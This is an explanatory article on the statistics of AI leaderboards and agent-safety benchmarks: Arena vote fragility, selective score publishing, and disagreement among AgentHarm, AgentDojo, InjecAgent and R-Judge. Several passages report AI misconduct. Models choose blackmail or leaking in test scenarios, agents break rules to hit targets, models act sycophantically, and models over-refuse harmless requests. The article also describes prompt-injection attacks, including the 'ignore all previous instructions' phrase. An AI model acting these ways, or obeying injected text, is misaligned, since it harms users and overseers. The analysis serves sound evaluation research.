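Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a 17-point lead raises the leader's chance to 52.4%. Arena picks the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, because beating a strong model is better evidence of strength than beating a weak one.

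The formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. Arena has counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win plus one loss. The choice of rule seems to matter little. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses a related method, dropping ties left the ranking unchanged on three datasets and swapped two pairs of models on a fourth.

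Singh and colleagues list the assumptions behind the scores. The recorded votes have to be a fair sample, and a chain of comparisons has to connect every model to every other. Strength has to be transitive, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. A Bradley–Terry ranking therefore never contains a cycle, even if the voters' preferences do.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Against evenly matched opponents and without ties, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 11 points. If one place corresponds to 3.4 points, a model would need roughly 42,000 votes to reduce that error to 1.7 points, or half a place.

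### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. They confirmed every reversal they report this way, but they may have missed smaller sets.

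In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

Such votes matter so much because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a loss lowers a model's score in proportion to its chance of winning. Losing to a weak opponent that the model had a 95% chance of beating lowers its score almost twice as much as losing to an equal.

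| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench's rankings were the most stable, which could be because it has carefully written questions (80 of them), expert judges or only six models. Using a language model as the judge did not clearly make rankings more or less fragile.

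These are worst cases, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 must have been nearly level to begin with, so it is sensible to treat them as tied. Basketball rankings are fragile in the same way, which doesn't make the games meaningless. But Huang and colleagues also tested the more cautious rankings that Arena builds from confidence intervals, and even there, in some arenas, a model that was alone in first place lost that status after a small share of the votes was removed.

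### Choosing which score to publish

A developer who tests several versions of a model in private and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If ten identical copies are each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With twenty copies, it will be about 19 points too high. When scores are as closely spaced as Singh and colleagues found, an extra 15 points would raise a model four or five places.

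*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the Llama 4 release. The size of the advantage is disputed. In one passage, the paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of simulating votes, so the assumed width of the curve determined the result. A simulation with 50 identical versions found an effect about a tenth as large.

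Identical versions of a model get different scores only by luck, but a company's candidates usually differ in quality too. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A company that can pick the version voters prefer has an advantage over a rival that gets one try, though picking it isn't an error if the company then releases that version.

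LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the bias fades quickly as new votes come in, and promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions. New votes do reduce the part of the bias that comes from luck. If luck put a model 15 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 6,000 would cut the expected excess to about 4. But more votes don't remove the advantage of having had more versions to choose from. Under Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, a score from before a model's release stays marked as preliminary, and the provider must give access for at least 30 days, which leaves time for new votes.

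Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, as their paper discloses. They also found that Arena gave companies very unequal amounts of data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

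### Training for chosen tasks

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place. It assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and doesn't change its other scores. The calculation covers every model on two leaderboards: 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems.

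| Rule | MMLU, median model | BIG-Bench Hard, median model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

When a leaderboard ranks models by average score, a developer's best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement, because a jump from 40 to 100 on one of them makes up for being slightly behind on many others. When it ranks them by win rate, finishing 30 points ahead of every rival on a task counts the same as finishing one point ahead, so the developer has to win on many more tasks.

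Strong contenders are more of a concern than the median model because they need much less improvement to take first place. A developer with a weak model would need an implausible leap. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough to put three of the 22 models (14%) on top under the average and one (5%) under the win rate. Each count includes the current leader, which needs no training.

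Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, training on leaked questions rarely produces perfect scores and can make a model worse elsewhere. Their result also doesn't settle which rule to use. The win rate is the hardest to rig by training, but other entrants can change the order, so a developer could rig it by submitting weak copies instead. HELM used the win rate from the start but moved to average scores in a 2025 leaderboard, partly for this reason.

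### A stable ranking can still leave people out

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that more votes wouldn't fix. If 60% of users rank six models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority. Someone who tries the top three models will then try *a*, *b* and *c*, which 40% of users consider the three worst.

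In a second population, users have ten different rankings among them, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, so the same top three suits everybody. Each pair of models still splits the vote 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry scores are identical in the two populations. Nobody can tell from the votes on pairs which population is using the site without also tracking who cast them.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called *local stability*. A list of the top *k* models fails if more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all of them. Replacing *c* with *f* would make the list pass.

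They then built a simulated population from real Arena votes, with 20 models and groups of users based on the 20 largest prompt categories. When users stayed close to their group's ranking, the Bradley–Terry list failed the test for the top four and the top five. In the top-four case, more than a quarter of the simulated users preferred some excluded model to all four on the list. When users within each group varied widely, no large factions remained and the list passed everywhere. Two alternative methods passed in every case.

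This experiment uses simulated voters, so it doesn't show how many real users Arena leaves out. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a guarantee for only one of the two alternatives, and it is loose. At best, it limits the dissatisfied share for a list of *k* models to roughly 64/*k*, which is informative only if the list has more than 64 models. The methods also require choosing each user's pairs based on that user's earlier answers, so Arena couldn't simply apply them to its stored votes.

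### Paired tests, rank intervals and ties

The easiest way to reduce noise is to compare models on the same questions. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.5 percentage points. If they answer the same 500 questions and only 10% are answered correctly by one model but not the other, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Matching that precision with separate sets would take about three times as many questions per model.

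A *rank interval* turns such comparisons into a range of positions. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests each model against every rival on the same items and corrects for the number of tests. If two of nine rivals are significantly better than a model and five are significantly worse, its position is between 3rd and 5th.

The bootstrap, a common alternative, redraws the items at random many times and records the range of positions each model takes. It works badly when models are truly equal. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true positions 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% of the time when some were. Their own method stayed at 98% or above.

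Arena shows models as tied when their intervals overlap, which is clearer than a false order but can hide differences that a direct test would find. If two scores have independent standard errors of 10 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 39 points, although a direct test would find a difference from 28 points. Model A can also tie with model B, and B with model C, while A is clearly better than C.

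An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a single look at the data, so someone who checks a leaderboard every day will eventually see a false change. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers benchmark intervals that remain valid however often people look.

All these methods describe uncertainty about a ranking that more data would settle. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), which recommends rank intervals over score intervals, covers a single benchmark and leaves combining several to future work. Neuhof and Benjamini combine tasks to predict the range of positions a model would take on a new task of the same kind. In their simulations, adding more tasks didn't narrow this range, because it reflects how much a model's position really varies from task to task. To get useful ranges from a leaderboard of 44 models and 51 datasets, they also had to accept a weak guarantee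 that each range would contain the true position at least 45% of the time.

With a million test items per metric, the intervals for A, B and C would shrink to single positions. A would be first on task success, second on injection resistance and third on refusal, and these differences would not be due to sampling noise.

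## How far safety benchmarks disagree about the same models

A, B and C disagree because the example gives each model a different weakness. Real models might not differ in this way, since a model that is careful in one situation could be careful in all of them. Two studies from 2026 checked this by running the same models through several agent safety benchmarks.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

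Li and colleagues chose four benchmarks that tempt an agent to misbehave in different ways:

| Benchmark | Source of the pressure | What counts as unsafe | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | A user asks for a harmful job, such as fraud, that takes several tool calls | The agent does the job, according to a judge model with human-written criteria | 50 |
| AgentDojo | An attacker hides instructions in emails, web pages or files that the agent reads during an ordinary task | The agent achieves the attacker's goal, according to a program that inspects the result | 250 |
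| InjecAgent | A single tool result, given directly to the model, contains hidden instructions | The agent calls the attacker's tool | 50 |
| ODCV-Bench | The agent has a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking a rule | The median severity rating from a panel of judge models is 3 or more | 78–80 |

These are the published unsafe rates, in percent:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
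|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
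| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest unsafe rate on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the lowest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest on ODCV-Bench and ties for the highest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, meaning unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. Recalculating W from the rounded scores above, using the eleven models with complete results and the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is still below the average expected by chance.

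Because InjecAgent hardly separates these models, the study is closer to a comparison of three benchmarks than of four.

There was little reason to expect most of these rankings to match. AgentHarm tests whether a model refuses its own user, while ODCV-Bench tests whether it cuts corners when nobody has asked it to. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal and resistance to injection draw on different abilities. They also classify benchmarks on six features, such as the source of the pressure and the scoring method, and argue that differences in these features predict conflicting rankings. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent share four of the six features, more than any other pair, and their scores conflict the most.

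Agreement was much higher when only the tasks changed. AgentDojo groups its tasks by setting, and the rankings from banking, Slack, travel and office work had pairwise tau values of 0.76 to 0.92.

### A possible error of direction

AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the one pair that should agree, yet three models scored 100% on one and 0% on the other.

Part of this gap could be real, because the two benchmarks use different attack text. InjecAgent's text is an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. AgentDojo's is written as a polite message from the user, asking the model to do something else first. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both texts on GPT-4o in the same environment. InjecAgent's text worked 5.7% of the time and AgentDojo's 57.7%. A score of 0% against a crude, well-known attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. NIST found something similar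 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor but was far more vulnerable to new attacks written specifically for it.

The other possibility is that the AgentDojo column is inverted. In the original benchmark, each attack has a function called "security" that checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, so a positive result means the attack worked. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus security. If their software kept the original meaning, they reported the share of attacks that failed.

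They ran AgentDojo through a testing framework called Inspect, and their task groups match those in the *AgentDojo* version from Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run tests. That version's documentation doesn't settle the matter, because it defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then describes the same metric in brackets as the attack success rate, which is the opposite.

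Several things suggest an error. To score 100%, a model must obey every attack and complete every malicious task, some of which take up to twenty steps in the original benchmark. In Inspect Evals' own runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 83% of ordinary tasks when it was not under attack. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time, close to the 7.3% on AgentDojo's leaderboard. It would be surprising if a later Claude model obeyed all of these attacks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted nearly all of them. Reversing the column would also put GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0% on both injection benchmarks.

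Llama 4 Maverick's results are some evidence against a reversal. It was the only model with a high attack success rate on InjecAgent (42%), which fits its published 92% on AgentDojo better than the 8% a reversal would give. It could still have scored 8% on AgentDojo by failing to complete the attacker's tasks. Li and colleagues argue that the 100% scores are genuine because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and because the rankings were consistent across AgentDojo's task groups. That consistency isn't evidence for or against a reversal, because the rankings would agree just as well if all of them were reversed.

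An error therefore looks likely but is unconfirmed. Rerunning a few of the Claude cases and reading the transcripts would settle the question. Correcting an error would change the headline result substantially. With AgentDojo reversed, W would rise from about 0.19 to about 0.56, and the benchmarks would no longer conflict over Grok and GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 would be safer on both.

Some disagreement would remain. Much of the higher W comes from Grok, which would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench order 20 pairs of models the same way and 19 the opposite way, with ties on the other six. These two benchmarks measure different things, and neither one's results depend on how AgentDojo was scored.

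### Seven models and eighteen models

Wang and colleagues ran up to 22 models from nine organisations on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to check whether it agrees with InjecAgent. Eighteen completed the other three. These four had quite different profiles (all scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer):

| Model | R-Judge, harmless records recognised | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
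|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the eighteen models on AgentHarm, the worst at recognising harmless records and the second worst on InjecAgent. But o3-mini did well on all three, so a developer choosing among them could find a good candidate without deciding which benchmark matters most.

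The correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across eighteen. The early negative correlation seemed to arise because the models that did least harm were over-cautious and flagged even harmless records as dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B fits that explanation well.

But seven models are too few to support that conclusion. At that sample size, a Spearman correlation needs a magnitude of at least about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and unrelated rankings would produce a magnitude of 0.5 or more about a quarter of the time.

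Eighteen models are also too few to settle the question. The correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which organisation's models were left out. A modest trade-off could still exist, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model that avoids harm must also be over-cautious.

Wang and colleagues also compared AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, which ought to agree because both measure whether models help with harmful requests. StrongREJECT tests this in conversation, and the study added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The two scores had a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for general knowledge. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the result covers only models that could complete AgentHarm's tool calls. Even so, this was the strongest adjusted association in the study, and it was between the tests that overlapped most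 in what they measure.

### How F1 can reward a model for crying wolf

R-Judge's headline metric, F1, can make two very different models look equally good. Suppose a share π of the records is unsafe and a program labels every record "unsafe". It catches all the unsafe records, a share π of the total. It raises false alarms on the rest, a share 1 − π, and misses nothing. Putting these into the earlier formula gives

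F1 = 2π / (2π + (1 − π) + 0) = 2π / (1 + π).

For R-Judge, this gives the 0.690 mentioned earlier, but the baseline depends heavily on the share of records that are unsafe. It would be 0.95 if 90% were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. An F1 of 0.7 could therefore be excellent on a benchmark with few unsafe records and below the baseline on one with many.

The five models that scored below the baseline had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57 because they missed many of the unsafe records. According to the table, o3-mini recognised 97% of harmless records, and its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B called almost everything unsafe, which implies nearly the same F1, about 0.70.

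A developer using F1 would see a tie where balanced accuracy shows a large gap, 0.76 to 0.52. F1 does not directly count harmless records that are correctly recognised. This omission may be acceptable if the agent's overseers can easily check a false alarm, but not if every alarm stops the agent's work.

### Safety from refusing or blocking too much

The same problem affects benchmarks that contain only harmful requests or attacks, as B's refusal score showed. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 measure only safety. The other 16 also measure usefulness in some way, but only one directly tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests.

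AgentDojo's tests of defences on GPT-4o show what a safety score can miss. Debenedetti and colleagues tried several ways of protecting the model:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| Stop the agent when a detector suspects an injection | 8.0% | 41.5% |
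| Limit the agent in advance to the tools it needs | 6.8% | 73.1% |

The detector is nearly as good at preventing successful attacks as limiting the tools, and much better than repeating the request. But it ranks last on ordinary work because it often stops the agent when there is no attack. A benchmark that reported only the first column would therefore disagree with one that reported only the second, even though both would be accurate. Limiting the tools made the agent safer without making it less useful here, so the two measures don't have to conflict.

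A tester can expose blanket refusal by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, without mentioning safety in the instructions. Their four safety benchmarks included StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden requests, and FORTRESS, with 500 adversarial requests and 500 harmless ones. After a second round of training, one assistant's score for harmful help on StrongREJECT rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The rise may not be a loss of safety, because the earlier 2.6 could have come from refusing too much rather than from good judgement. FORTRESS can help to distinguish the two, because a model that refuses everything will do well on its adversarial half and badly on its harmless half.

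StrongREJECT and the harmless half of FORTRESS should therefore disagree about an over-cautious model. Averaging them into one safety score would hide why they disagree, and a model that refuses everything could get the same average as one that answers everything.

### Safety from failing to answer

A weak model can also look safe because it can't do the harmful task. AgentHarm's score is based on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, although Wang and colleagues' summary scores don't separate its refusals from its failures.

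The first AgentDojo results had a similar pattern. Command R+ completed 25% of ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 78% of ordinary tasks, but attacks on it succeeded 34% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, completing 67% of ordinary tasks with an attack success rate of 11%, so a model can perform ordinary tasks well and still resist most attacks.

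*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* examines this problem in 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The study ran them on five suites:

- AirBench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies.
- SALAD-Bench has 21,318 prompts covering a broad range of unsafe behaviour.
- HarmBench, in this version, has 400 harmful requests.
- Simple Safety Tests has 100 short, obviously unsafe requests.
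- BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias.

The rankings varied by benchmark. Google's Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, BBQ and AirBench, but Llama 3.2 Instruct led on Simple Safety Tests. Larger models weren't reliably safer. On AirBench, the two smallest versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored better than the larger ones.

On the four suites other than BBQ, a safe response scored 1, a harmful one 0 and an ambiguous one 0.5. Nonsense usually counts as ambiguous, so a model that produced only nonsense would average about 0.5. A fluent model that refused 40% of requests and complied with the rest would average 0.4. The first model would get the higher safety score, but that score doesn't measure what it would do if it understood the request.

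Ambiguous verdicts were common, and became more so as the models' answers grew less fluent and strayed further from the prompt. They also depended on the prompts' complexity. A suite with long, difficult prompts may therefore rank small models partly by how well they can read and write. This fits the finding that rankings were steadier on Simple Safety Tests, which has short prompts, and on BBQ, which doesn't use the three-way scoring.

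A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters had almost zero accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ because it often began with words such as "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C, so its score reflects a formatting failure and provides little information about bias.

BBQ measures something different from the other suites, so there was no reason to expect the same ranking. AirBench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests all test whether a model helps with harmful or forbidden requests, so they should agree more. But AirBench covers many policy issues that the others don't, and SALAD-Bench used a different judge, whose scores the researchers had to convert into the three categories. An experiment would have to vary these differences separately to show how much each contributes.

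### Safety scores that track capability

Agreement between safety benchmarks can also be misleading, because two benchmarks that both reward general ability may rank models similarly without measuring safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that apparent progress on safety can be hard to separate from progress in general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

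Wang and colleagues' later results suggest that this depends on the metric as well as the benchmark. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 20 models, these were the correlations with three R-Judge metrics:

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
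| Harmless records recognised | +0.16 | +0.07 |

F1 and balanced accuracy both reward a model for catching unsafe records. The third metric only measures how well a model recognises harmless ones, and it was almost unrelated to knowledge. A researcher could therefore use the same verdicts to conclude that R-Judge is mostly a capability test or hardly one at all, depending on the metric. The number of models also mattered. Among the first nine, the correlation between MMLU and recognising harmless records had been 0.85.

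A safety metric can be valid even if it correlates with capability. A model has to understand an agent's actions to judge whether they were dangerous, so more capable models should score higher on R-Judge. The correlation is a problem when someone treats the score as evidence of good behaviour, because a model may recognise that an action is harmful and still take it.

Benchmarks that test behaviour had weaker or opposite relationships with capability. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). Adding 19 more models shrank the correlation to −0.16, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true relationship may not have changed. In a similar expansion, the correlation between knowledge and safety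 against jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34.

Models with similar knowledge also behaved very differently depending on who developed them. In the original group, Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%. MMLU and GPQA don't measure skill with tools or planning, so some of the differences between developers could reflect capabilities the study didn't adjust for.

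## Telling measurement effects from real differences between models

Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently because they measure different things, or because of chance, the scorer, the prompts or the test conditions. If model B refuses more fraud requests than model C, but C resists more prompt injection, a buyer learns how the two models differ. If B leads only under one judge's instructions, its lead is mostly a *measurement effect*, meaning that it depends on how the models were tested.

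Readers can seldom tell from published scores why benchmarks disagree, because benchmarks tend to differ in several ways at once. The agent-safety benchmarks differed in their tasks, their scorers and the pressure they put on the agent. A tester has to change one of these at a time to find the cause.

### Crossing prompts with scorers

Suppose two benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests. One has short prompts and a lenient scorer, and gives B 95 and C 90. The other has long prompts and a strict scorer, and gives B 68 and C 79. Either the prompts or the scorers could have caused the reversal. A *crossed design* tests both explanations by using every prompt set with every scorer:

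| | Lenient scorer | Strict scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | B 95, C 90 | B 70, C 80 |
| Long prompts | B 93, C 87 | B 68, C 79 |

B leads under the lenient scorer and C leads under the strict one, whichever prompts they get, so the change of leader comes from the scorer. Switching to the strict scorer lowers B's score by 25 points and C's by only 8 to 10, perhaps because B explains its refusals in detail and the strict scorer counts that detail as harmful. An unequal shift like this is called an *interaction* between model and scorer.

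Khan and Hadfield-Menell used this design for their 13 models, with five prompt sets and five scorers. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when they changed only the scorer and 0.099 when they changed only the prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, with a one-sided p-value of 0.05. They call this suggestive, which seems right for so few models and benchmarks.

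Scorers disagreed much more on some prompts than on others. The average standard deviation across scorers was 0.197 for HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had selected with a toxicity filter, and 0.107 for StrongREJECT's prompts, which ask for specific, checkable information. A tester can therefore reduce the scorer's influence by choosing clear-cut requests, but the benchmark will then contain fewer of the borderline requests on which models may differ most.

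Models in the middle of the ranking moved most. The seven with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, compared with at most 0.78 for the six most stable models. This is partly because a model in last place can only move up. But the three models that moved most were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine, so a hospital or bank choosing among such models has particular reason to try a second scorer.

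The experiment doesn't show which part of a scorer matters, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped whole scorers, each combining a judge model, instructions, a scale and a threshold. Separating the parts' effects would take another crossed design, with several judge models following the same instructions.

### Changing the test conditions

Models can also change places when they answer the same questions in a different format. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 70 questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models answered each question both by choosing from a list and in their own words. The table gives the percentage of responses that avoided sycophancy:

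| Model | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus by 15 points on multiple-choice questions but trails it by 15 when the models write their own answers. The scoring method may contribute to this reversal along with the format, because a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the written ones. Having the judge model score both would help separate the effect of format from the effect of scoring.

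No single correction for format would work across benchmarks. When the models wrote their own answers, their average score rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, a test of social bias, but fell from 85.4% to 76.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

A scaffold can change the format without the tester noticing. Gringras also tested a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate model call and combines the results. Across four safety benchmarks, it lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points, but the splitting step had dropped the answer options from nearly all of those calls.

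On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Claude Opus gave 189 safe answers without the scaffold and 157 with it. When Gringras restored the answer options that the scaffold had left out, Claude gave 186. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 158 to 143 with the scaffold and stayed at 143 with the options restored, so missing options don't seem to explain its decline. A company that deployed this scaffold would get the worse answers whatever the cause, but Claude's drop is weak evidence that the model itself becomes more biased or less truthful when it works as an agent.

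Sometimes the instructions and the scorer contradict each other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found this in their own run of bAbI, an older reasoning test. They told models to answer in one word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". The scorer marked any one-word answer to these wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues dropped bAbI and three similar benchmarks after comparing their rankings with HELM's.

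Capability rankings can depend on the scaffold too. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but they included only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. When Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Someone who plans to use a different scaffold therefore can't rely on any of these leads.

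### Same construct, different methods

Disagreement that remains under matched conditions may mean that the benchmarks measure different constructs. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this by measuring several constructs with several methods. Scores for the same construct should agree across methods (*convergent validity*), and they should agree more than scores for different constructs do, even when those come from the same method (*discriminant validity*). If a benchmark's fraud and privacy scores agree more than its fraud scores agree with another benchmark's fraud scores, the scores may reflect the benchmark more than the kind of harm.

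Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this test to ten categories of harm, using rank correlations across the 13 models. Six of them show the range:

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
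| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The benchmarks agree well about fraud and poorly about privacy and hate, so the choice of benchmark could change which model appears to protect privacy best. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. One was a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, where the scorers disagreed about whether an explanation without usable steps was harmful.

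Fraud passes the test by only 0.029, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Its high correlations show that the benchmarks rank models similarly on helping with fraud, but the models that help with fraud mostly help with other harms too, so the benchmarks may be measuring a general willingness to comply. Including three models modified not to refuse probably raised these correlations as well, since most safety benchmarks will rank such models as less safe.

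Desai and colleagues made a similar comparison with a much larger set of 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and grouped the other 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Correlations among benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for recognising unsafe content were often near zero or negative. The difference between capability and safety was 0.38 among models released from October 2024 onwards and 0.21 among older models, so weak early models don't explain the gap.

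Good benchmarks can disagree with each other. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that needn't correlate. Bias may similarly have several sides, so a model can be fair about gender in one setting and unfair in another. If so, a developer can't report one bias benchmark as evidence about bias in general.

Capability benchmarks, by contrast, agreed with each other, but tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as strongly as they did with other tests of knowledge. Leaving out summarisation, the average correlation was the same within capability concepts as between them. A model that leads on reasoning benchmarks may therefore just be better overall, rather than especially good at reasoning.

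Scores also depended more on the choice of benchmark than on which group of people the questions were about. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated closely, while gender bias scores from two different benchmarks correlated much less. The two correlations differed by 0.72 on average. This is strong evidence of a method effect, because Campbell and Fiske's test requires the opposite pattern.

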